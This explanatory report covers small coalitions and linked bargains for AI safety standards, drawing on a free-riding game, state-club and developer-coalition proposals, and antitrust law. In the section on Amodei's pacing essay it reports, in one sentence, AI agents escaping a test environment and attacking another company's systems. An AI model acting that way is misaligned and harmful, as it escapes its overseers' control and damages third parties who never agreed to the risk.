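# Small coalitions and linked bargains for AI safety standards

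## Why broad agreement fails, and what small coalitions and linked bargains offer

A minilateral coalition is a small group of the parties whose participation matters most to a problem, who make an agreement without waiting for the rest. Issue-linkage makes agreement on one issue conditional on agreement on another, as a promise or as a threat. Governments have used both in trade and environmental diplomacy, and some people who work on AI policy now look to them for help with safety standards, which are shared rules on how companies test, secure, report on, release or withhold their most capable AI models. These companies are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability.

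Multilateralism is the usual alternative to minilateralism, and differs from it mainly in being inclusive. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) follows the political scientist John Ruggie in defining it as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. There is already a lot of multilateral activity on AI, and the United Nations' advisory body counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles. But Natorski writes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant forums.

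### A game with eight players

A small game shows why parties who would all gain from a standard may still fail to adopt it. The game has eight players, which could be states or companies. Adopting a safety standard lowers the adopter's payoff by 10 and raises the payoff of all eight players, including the adopter, by 4 each. A player that adopts alone therefore loses 6. If all eight adopt, each gains 32 and loses 10, ending up 22 better off than if nobody had adopted.

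A player who is sure that the other seven will adopt ends with 22 if it joins them. If it holds out, it gets 28 from their adoptions and bears none of the burden of adopting.

| Other players that adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 7 | 22 | 28 |

Holding out is better by 6 in every row because adopting costs a player 10 and returns it only 4. The other 28 units of benefit go to the other seven players. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not contribute, a public good, and enjoying it without contributing is called free-riding. If all eight players reason this way, nobody adopts and everybody gets zero.

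For a frontier developer, the cost of 10 has several parts. Testing takes staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Security against theft costs money and slows the company's own researchers. Outside evaluators need staff to answer their questions and access to systems the company would rather keep to itself. Delay may well be the largest part, because a model waiting for a safety review earns nothing while a rival's model is on sale.

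The cost of delay also differs from the rest because it depends on what rivals do. If they wait too, a developer loses some revenue but not its place in the market. The game fixes this cost at 10 for simplicity, which may be too pessimistic. If the cost fell below 4 once the others had adopted, each player would want to adopt too, and the remaining problem would be whether players could trust each other to do so.

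A developer that acts alone can also face penalties that have nothing to do with its rivals. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) reports that the United States government cut ties with the developer Anthropic and designated it a national security risk after it refused to lift its limits on two military uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The case fits the game only loosely, because these were limits on use and the penalty came from a customer. Still, a customer can pressure one company with unusual limits much more easily than a whole industry that shares them.

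### What happens when everyone is at the table

The economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of supplying the best amount of a collective good. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, reports that scholars of climate diplomacy applied this to the United Nations talks. They argued that universal participation gives a say to many countries that have no interest in a workable compromise, which reduces the outcome to the lowest common denominator. When a text needs everyone's consent, each objector can strike out the clause it dislikes, leaving only what the least willing party will accept. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, similarly expected the common ground on AI to narrow as a broader range of countries joined.

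They published on 10 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The next day the co-hosts, France and India, presented a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. According to the Law Gazette, 60 national governments signed it, including China's, as did the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

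The United States and Britain had opposite reasons, so far as they gave any, for declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The American government issued no formal explanation, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Twycross (2025), a British minister, later repeated the official account in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, saying that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little in it on the harder questions of national security and too little practical clarity on global governance.

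Not everyone accepted the British explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. A trade association welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. If the stated reasons were the real ones, no edit could have won over both governments, because firmer language on security governance would have met Britain's objection but put the United States off even more.

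Free-riding does not fully explain what happened at Paris. Signing a statement of ambitions would have cost each of the two governments far less than 10, and Vance doubted that the measures were worth adopting, rather than arguing that others should bear the cost. Suppose a government believes that each adoption brings every player a benefit of 1, while others believe the benefit is 4. By its estimate, all eight players together gain 8 from an adoption that costs 10, so the standard is not worth adopting. Negotiating in a smaller group does not resolve that disagreement, and almost any small coalition on frontier AI would want the United States as a member.

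A year later the United States did sign a broad declaration, but it committed its signatories to very little. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 closed with a declaration from 86 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) counts more than 90 endorsers and describes the principles as voluntary. At the same summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

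The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with representatives from 170 countries. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) describes polite consensus on the surface and a marked reluctance by the United States and China to make collective commitments. At a summit the same week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Speaking mainly about protecting children, she also told reporters that countries acting together could shape the rules before any global framework exists (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

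### The smallest number that matters

Baerbock's conclusion has a longer history. *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces the word "minilateralism" to the political economist Miles Kahler in 1992 and credits the journalist Moisés Naím with making it popular. Kahler and Naím used the word rather differently.

In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*, Naím called trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree a fool's errand. He noted that the last successful global trade agreement dated from 1994 and the last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation from 1995. He proposed negotiating instead among "the smallest possible number of countries" that could have the largest possible effect on a given problem. This "magic number" varies with the subject. For trade he suggested the Group of Twenty, with 85 percent of the world economy, and for climate change the 20 largest polluters, with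 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. Nuclear proliferation needed 21 countries and African poverty about a dozen. Naím granted that the countries left out would call this undemocratic. He answered that the deals should stay open to anyone willing to follow the founders' rules, and that exclusion was a smaller evil than stalemate.

One early reply, Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), complained that the discussion largely ignored law and norms. A more practical worry is how many countries a coalition needs. When the Carnegie Endowment (2013) published a restatement of the idea, the climate example had become the 10 largest polluters. Falkner found proposals for climate groups ranging from two to about twenty members, because their designers disagreed about what makes a country relevant. The same problem arises for AI. According to Nolan, the United States and China control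 roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A coalition based on computing power would therefore need only two members, but the number grows quickly if relevance depends on markets, suppliers or the people at risk.

Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, begins instead with the order that the United States promoted after 1945. That order was opposed to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which were thought to give the powerful leverage over the weak, and its entry requirements were low enough that poorer and weaker states could hope to take part. Falkner quotes Kahler's definition of minilateralism as a "system of governance through great power collaboration". Kahler's cases are large negotiations on trade, the law of the sea and the ozone layer, and he examines how such bodies cope with their size, including through voting rules and caucuses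 of like-minded states. He also notes that an agreement can suffer when too few states join. By 1989 only fourteen developing countries had become parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, and he considered the threat to the regime real. Naím's small group is a way around the universal body, at least at first, but Kahler's account shows that the two have existed side by side and that the states left out may later have to be brought in.

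Falkner argues that small groups make negotiation easier because there are fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side-deals to strike. Negotiators can also target their linkages better, and they have less reason to posture behind closed doors. His main example is the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where two weeks of talks among all parties failed to produce a treaty and a handful of leaders then agreed on a short political statement. But he doubts that small groups can overcome the structural barriers to an ambitious agreement. The game's result is consistent with that doubt, since all eight players still prefer to hold out even though eight is a tiny number by diplomatic standards.

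The game's own magic number is three, the smallest group whose members do better by adopting without the rest than by doing nothing. Two players who adopt together each receive 8 and give up 10, for a net loss of 2. Three each receive 12 and give up 10, for a net gain of 2. But each of the five outsiders also receives 12 and gives up nothing. Whether the three stay together when they can see this is a separate problem.

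### Making up the difference of 6

Negotiators who want more than a better conversation have to change the payoffs. In the game, they must make adoption more attractive by more than 6.

A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. If adopters also gained access to a market or a supply of chips worth 7 to each of them, and holdouts did not, every player would adopt. Safety itself cannot be the club good, because holdouts also benefit when a catastrophe is prevented. Falkner sees promise in club goods for a coalition of the willing, a minilateral coalition whose members select themselves, usually without a treaty or a permanent body. Self-selection makes such a group easy to start, but the parties who matter most may not join.

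A side payment is money, access or another benefit that a party receives for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. Any two players gain 8 between them when a third adopts. If they paid the third player 7 to adopt, they would come out 1 ahead between them, and the third player would also be 1 better off. But every other player gains from the same adoption and would prefer that someone else pay for it, so the free-riding problem recurs over who makes the payment.

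With issue-linkage, the 6 comes from a different negotiation. A government that cares little about safety standards may care a great deal about tariffs, military protection or imports of advanced chips. Its partners can offer a concession on one of those issues if it adopts the standards, or threaten to withdraw one if it does not, so no money has to change hands. The concession must be worth more to the government than what it loses by adopting the standards, and the government must believe that its partners will withhold the concession if it does not adopt them.

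Those who favour small coalitions for AI disagree about who should form them. Some want a club of states that rewards its members and excludes everyone else. Others favour a coalition of frontier developers, who would bear the costs and could agree among themselves. A third group favours the middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic or economic weight. Opponents of all three approaches argue that only a bargain between Washington and Beijing, or a universal body, can cover the problem.

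They disagree on six questions. Can a small coalition hold together when each member would gain by leaving the burden to the others? When can linking two issues produce an agreement that neither could produce alone? Did linkage help states negotiate military alliances? Do the proposed coalitions control anything that developers need and cannot get elsewhere? Have developers ever given up anything significant under commitments they shared with their rivals? Does a small coalition attract outsiders over time, or does it become a bloc that they organise against?

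## The case for a club of states that rewards members and excludes others

Permission to trade is one club good that governments control. A few states could adopt the standard, keep trading AI products and chips with one another, and stop trading them with everyone else. Supporters hope that states that already trust one another will agree quickly, and that the benefits of membership will then attract states that would have weakened a universal treaty.

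Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, call such groups governance clubs. They think clubs make decisions easier, and that a smaller group of frontier states or allies may have to deal with urgent risks first. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add that aligned states would share sensitive information more willingly and trust each other's judgement when they preferred not to share it.

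A club of states has less legitimacy than a worldwide body. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rates the ten states and the European Union that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI high on expertise and speed of response but low on legitimacy. Fort rates the worldwide membership of the main international standards committee low on expertise and speed but high on legitimacy. These ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but few supporters of a club would dispute them.

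### Certifying governments instead of companies

The most detailed proposal comes from Trager and colleagues, who want states to create an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI. Their definition of civilian AI excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. The organisation would certify governments and leave companies to their national regulators. To earn a certificate, a government would have to write the standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

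In the standards they sketch, a developer needs one licence to train and release any model that uses more than a set amount of computation in training, and another to be in the business of training such models. Large data centres also need a licence, and may not provide computing power to unlicensed developers. Most of the game's cost of 10 would therefore fall on the developer.

The organisation would check governments and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, for reasons of secrecy. An inspector judging an advanced model may need to learn how the developer trained it, and rival companies and states would like to have that information. Trager and colleagues expect frontier states to accept national regulators inside their companies much more readily than foreign inspectors. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies,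 which would also make joining cheaper.

Certified states would use trade to enforce the standards. They would ban AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain held a certificate. The ban could cover a hospital scanner as well as a chatbot, if the scanner's software came from an uncertified state. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. Linking trade to certification puts pressure on any government that wants its manufacturers to export and its data centres to buy chips.

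Some of the pressure on such a government would probably come from its own companies. Even if the scanner's manufacturer has tested its software carefully, it cannot win back its foreign customers until its government qualifies, so it has a reason to lobby for the rules. This is an inference from the plan. Trager and colleagues describe lobbying by companies under strict rules, which want their foreign rivals to face the same ones. They cite a view that this motive helped persuade American industry to support the Montreal Protocol. A company that sells mostly at home would have much less reason to lobby, and some exporters might find it easier to move their AI work to a certified state than to persuade their government.

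Members may also free-ride by leaving others to carry out the threat, since punishment usually hurts the punisher too. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions part of the standards themselves, so that a member that went on trading with uncertified states would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and states that wanted leniency would have to organise to get it. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version needs more political will at the start. It could also break down if a few key markets left, because the remaining members would be cutting themselves off from much of the world's trade.

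The size of the founding group matters for the same reason. In the game with eight players, adopting the standard leaves a player 6 worse off than holding out. Suppose that trade in AI goods with each other player is worth 3, and that members trade only with members. If five others have already joined, a player who joins gains trade worth 15 and loses trade worth 6 with the two still outside, for a net gain of 9, which exceeds the 6 lost by adopting the standard. If only four others have joined, the player gains 12 and loses 9, and the net gain of 3 is too small to offset that loss.

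Real markets differ greatly in size, so a few very large ones could have the same effect as five equal players. Trager and colleagues say that certification would become extremely desirable if most large markets adopted the import rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter piece by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the founders could be "just a few major players", whose trade policies would then give other states a reason to join. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club that relies on a similar penalty for outsiders.

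### What aviation and money laundering contribute

The plan is modelled on existing international regulation of aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but national regulators enforce its standards. If the American regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. An airline's access to these markets therefore depends on how well its own government regulates, as an AI company's would under the plan. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from states that fall short of the standards.

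Trager and colleagues report that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the agency was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. It is unclear how much the agency contributed to this improvement, because aircraft also improved greatly and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. Trager and colleagues also attribute much of the direct effect on safety to the wider network of national regulators, airlines and airports.

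The Financial Action Task Force plays a similar role for money laundering. It publishes recommendations, checks whether states have adopted them, and uses 11 intended outcomes to judge whether the authorities carry them out effectively. States with weak controls go on a "grey" or "black" list. An AI body would also need to examine both adoption and enforcement, since a government could pass an AI licensing law and then approve every application.

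Aviation shows that a state's access to foreign markets can depend on how well it regulates, but 52 governments negotiated the founding convention, so it is a weak precedent for starting small. The Financial Action Task Force is a better one because the Group of Seven created it. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside its full membership adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest.

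AI is a harder case than either in at least two ways. A border official can stop an aircraft when it lands, but a user can reach a model over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. They also point out that the major powers' interests are largely compatible in aviation but less so in AI. A government might use the monitoring system to find out what a rival's companies can do.

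They are more confident about trade law. The main trade treaties allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security. The World Trade Organization could still ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available, and the answer would depend on how states designed the ban.

### Chips for Peace

A certificate is worth most to a state that has AI products to sell or wants to buy a lot of chips. Many states have few such products and little demand for chips, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering them something more. O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, took the name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the groundwork for international bodies that promote civilian nuclear power while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

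Members would commit to regulating frontier AI within their own borders, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping outsiders from undercutting either effort, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The safety rules would be narrow, leaving each member free to regulate a model as it liked if tests showed that the model had no capabilities that add meaningfully to the risk of a large-scale catastrophe.

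O'Keefe designed the commitments to support each other. Regulation and export controls cost members money, and the shared benefits compensate them. The controls stop a non-member from attracting developers with lax rules, which would make every member's restraint pointless. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain in 2024.

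The shared benefits are a side payment, and O'Keefe wants the states that would receive them to help choose them. They could include subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. But a state that receives chips or a copy of a model could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model that runs on another member's computers would be safer for the donors because they could withdraw it, though recipients might dislike it for the same reason.

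O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the frontier development, because governments may find it harder to restrain their own projects and may be tempted to be lenient with national champions. If China builds its own semiconductor industry, the plan would be seriously weakened unless China joined.

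### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on democracies to form a coalition and draw in the rest of the world by making membership steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so. Safety standards are one part of the proposal. Within each country, Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Coalition members would coordinate these policies so that companies faced compatible rules and regulators could learn from one another.

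Members would also share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. They would help defend each other against hostile uses of AI and cooperate on unemployment and other economic shocks. They would also spread AI's benefits faster among themselves, for instance by aligning their approval of new medicines.

Amodei's reasons for excluding outsiders go well beyond enforcing a safety standard. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and suggests that a country three years behind could be like a medieval army facing Second World War marines. A member would therefore be joining something close to an alliance. His company, Anthropic, would benefit from a tighter chip embargo because it would hold back Chinese competitors, although the testing rules would also bind Anthropic.

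Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs, but it would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. One would stop American agencies from buying commercially collected personal data for mass analysis, which he says current law allows. If the coalition took that condition literally, the United States, its most important member, would have to change its own law to qualify. Every issue Amodei adds gives some governments another reason to join and others another reason to refuse.

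| Proposal | What members receive | What they give up | Who is excluded | Issues linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Access to certified markets, a chance to buy chips and models, help with inspections | Lax regulation of frontier AI, trade in AI goods with uncertified states | Any state without a certificate | Safety rules, market access, supply of inputs |
| O'Keefe | Frontier hardware and software, a share of AI's economic benefits | Lax regulation, uncontrolled exports; richer members also pay for the shared benefits | States that decline or break the commitments, and possibly non-democracies | Safety rules, development aid, export controls |
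| Amodei | Chips and chipmaking equipment, mutual defence, faster spread of benefits | Sales to adversaries, untested frontier models, AI-powered repression | Adversaries and states that do not meet the members' standards | Safety rules, chip supply, defence, civil liberties, economic policy |

### Whether the door is really open

The Decoder's headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* hints at the obvious objection that exclusion provokes rivalry. A state that cannot buy advanced chips has a stronger reason to make its own. It may also see the members' safety rules as a cover for holding it back, and it could form its own group with looser rules.

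The proposers reply that membership is open, or nearly open, to any state that accepts the rules. How convincing this is depends on what the rules require. Trager and colleagues propose regulation that both democracies and autocracies could adopt, and they leave states free to differ on matters such as privacy. Under their plan, China could sell AI products to members as soon as it earned a certificate, but it might still be unable to buy chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations.

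O'Keefe would admit "most states that are willing" and leaves open whether members must be democracies. Amodei would welcome less aligned countries that meet the standards, and hopes that the whole world will eventually join. But he also wants the coalition to contain and outcompete regimes that remain committed to repression. A government that relies on repression would have to change how it rules to buy chips, so it will probably treat the coalition as an opponent, even if the members sincerely promise to let it in.

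Less hostile outsiders may object for a different reason. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, complains that Amodei's essay treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although many are badly exposed to biological and cyber risks. He argues that states are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing, and that members cannot verify what happens in countries they have excluded. Ho and colleagues also worry that forming a club may make it harder to enlist other countries later.

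Trager and colleagues try to meet this concern through their organisation's design. They would give board seats to states with and without frontier developers, and suggest reserving some for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. A state that joined late could then gain a say over the rules it has to follow. They also want the founders to negotiate a universal agreement with all other states while building the club. The club would still exist if those talks failed, and knowing this may make the other states more willing to agree.

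Access to the members' chips may not stay valuable to China for long, because it would be worth much less if China could make equivalent ones. If the founders hope to trade that access for Chinese adoption of their standards, they would do better to make the offer while China still needs the chips.

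## The case for a coalition of the developers themselves

Before a club of states could regulate developers, its governments would have to agree on rules and write them into law. The developers could probably agree among themselves much sooner. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and their engineers usually know better than any ministry how those models behave and which tests are worth running.

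Developers that wait together also lose less than one that waits alone. Suppose, in a variant of the game, that testing, security and lost sales cost a developer only 3, but that it also loses 1 to each of the other seven developers that does not wait. A developer that adopts alone still loses 10. If the other seven adopt too, it loses 3 and gains 4 from its own adoption, so it has no reason to hold out.

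Nobody has to reward these developers for joining, but their agreement is fragile. One holdout raises each member's cost to 4, which cancels the gain, and with two holdouts every member would do better to leave. The coalition therefore needs almost every frontier developer, and its members need a way to check that the others are waiting.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, The Korea Times reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The signatories called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

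### From a research forum to a standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members compare methods for testing models, publish guidance and exchange information about threats. The forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* identified Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) as the only major frontier developer outside the forum, and described Chinese developers as still closing in on the frontier.

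The heads of several AI companies made a firmer proposal in June 2026, when they met the leaders of the Group of Seven in Évian, France. They asked governments to share some oversight work with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments not to "splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the proposal is self-serving, since companies can sell more easily into a market with one set of rules. It still recommends accepting the proposal, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable, like the Basel III capital rules that national regulators impose on banks.

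Hassabis published a fuller plan in July. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

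The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, although Musk called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. The companies may also have wanted to avoid a sudden government shutdown. TechCentral reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 a month earlier had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. A developer that expects such intervention has more to gain from a predictable review, even if the review delays it by a few weeks.

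Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. This is a serious gap, because two determined holdouts are enough to break the coalition in the modified game. The threat of losing the American market would have little effect on a developer that earns almost nothing there.

### Amodei's three steps

Hassabis's body would check models shortly before release. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026, and asked developers to slow the work leading up to a release. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports two reasons for the timing. First, developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, which left less time for safety research between models. Second, in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own,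 had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Amodei's first step is to place independent evaluators inside each developer, with roughly the access to its systems and training that an employee has. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company followed its own safety rules. They could presumably also tell rivals whether a developer was keeping a promise to wait, which would provide some of the confidence the modified game requires.

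In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. They could set checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain rate, its developer would have to meet specified safety requirements before training it further or releasing it. Developers could also limit the computing power they used for training, the kinds of training runs they did, or their use of AI to improve AI.

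The third step would extend the limits to undemocratic countries, with international inspections. Amodei considers this the hardest part, and he wants to preserve America's lead over China in the meantime. A lead would give the coalition some time, because a holdout that is far behind takes few customers from the developers that wait. Once the holdout catches up, those developers' losses could quickly exceed their gains from the agreement.

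Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument probably holds for dangers to customers, but it is less convincing for dangers to everyone else, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which had not chosen to buy a risky product.

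### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Google and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal.

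The model for both is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation funded by the American securities industry. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the American public must by law belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA gets its money and expertise from the industry, but its power over members comes largely from the state.

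The AI companies wanted federal oversight too. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies decided to go ahead without the government and tentatively chose the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

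According to Stan, the authority would set rules for how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and what outside auditors must do to be certified. Certified auditors would soon have customers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that all three companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 under the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement. But nobody has said publicly what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

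Losing the federal layer weakens the plan considerably. Without a law like the one that makes brokerages join FINRA, a developer can stay out, or leave when a standard becomes expensive. As a private club of AI developers, the authority also could not claim the protection from competition law that government supervision can bring. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their commissions without breaking competition law, because Congress had put the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge of supervising those rates.

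The authority does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. OpenAI's statement described work in progress, and in late September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. Hassabis had hoped a body would be running before the end of 2026. An opening by early 2027 would still be fast by diplomatic standards, partly because the plan leaves out the government that would have given the body its powers.

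### Why the law treats a shared delay differently from a shared test

In the modified game, an agreement works because it removes most of the disadvantage of waiting. But an agreement to wait is also the kind most likely to be punished under American antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, including agreements between rivals to fix prices or simply to restrict output, without considering any justification. They judge most other collaborations by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output and condemn it however good the safety reasons were. A court would view a promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, very differently.

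Safety has failed before as a defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It reasoned that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who wants an exception for a particular industry should ask Congress.

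David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, views the developers' position more favourably. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such an agreement. The doctrine allows companies to accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers weakened their position by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow.

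Bergmayer's distinction is partly a matter of presentation, because a demanding test can delay every model as effectively as an agreed pause. But with a test, a developer can release early by making its model safer sooner, so some competition remains. The table roughly applies the rules to what developers might do together.

| Joint action | Likely treatment under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Exchanging technical details of attacks and weaknesses | Low risk if the companies leave out prices, costs and product plans |
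| Safety research and common testing methods | Rule of reason |
| A shared release test, with each developer choosing its own timetable | Probably the rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out rivals |
| A cap on training or an agreed pause | A serious risk that a court condemns it outright |

A common standard can also break the law by being too low. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could break the law in the same way if they treated a shared safety test as the most that any of them would do.

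### What the developers can do without an exemption

Developers have several lawful ways to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can reduce the damages a court awards. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. A 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies says that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

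There is no broader guidance in place because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. They had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrow exemption for AI developers that share information about threats, such as attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. The bill's sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would remain intact. On this description, the bill would help developers warn each other about attacks but would not let them agree to delay a model.

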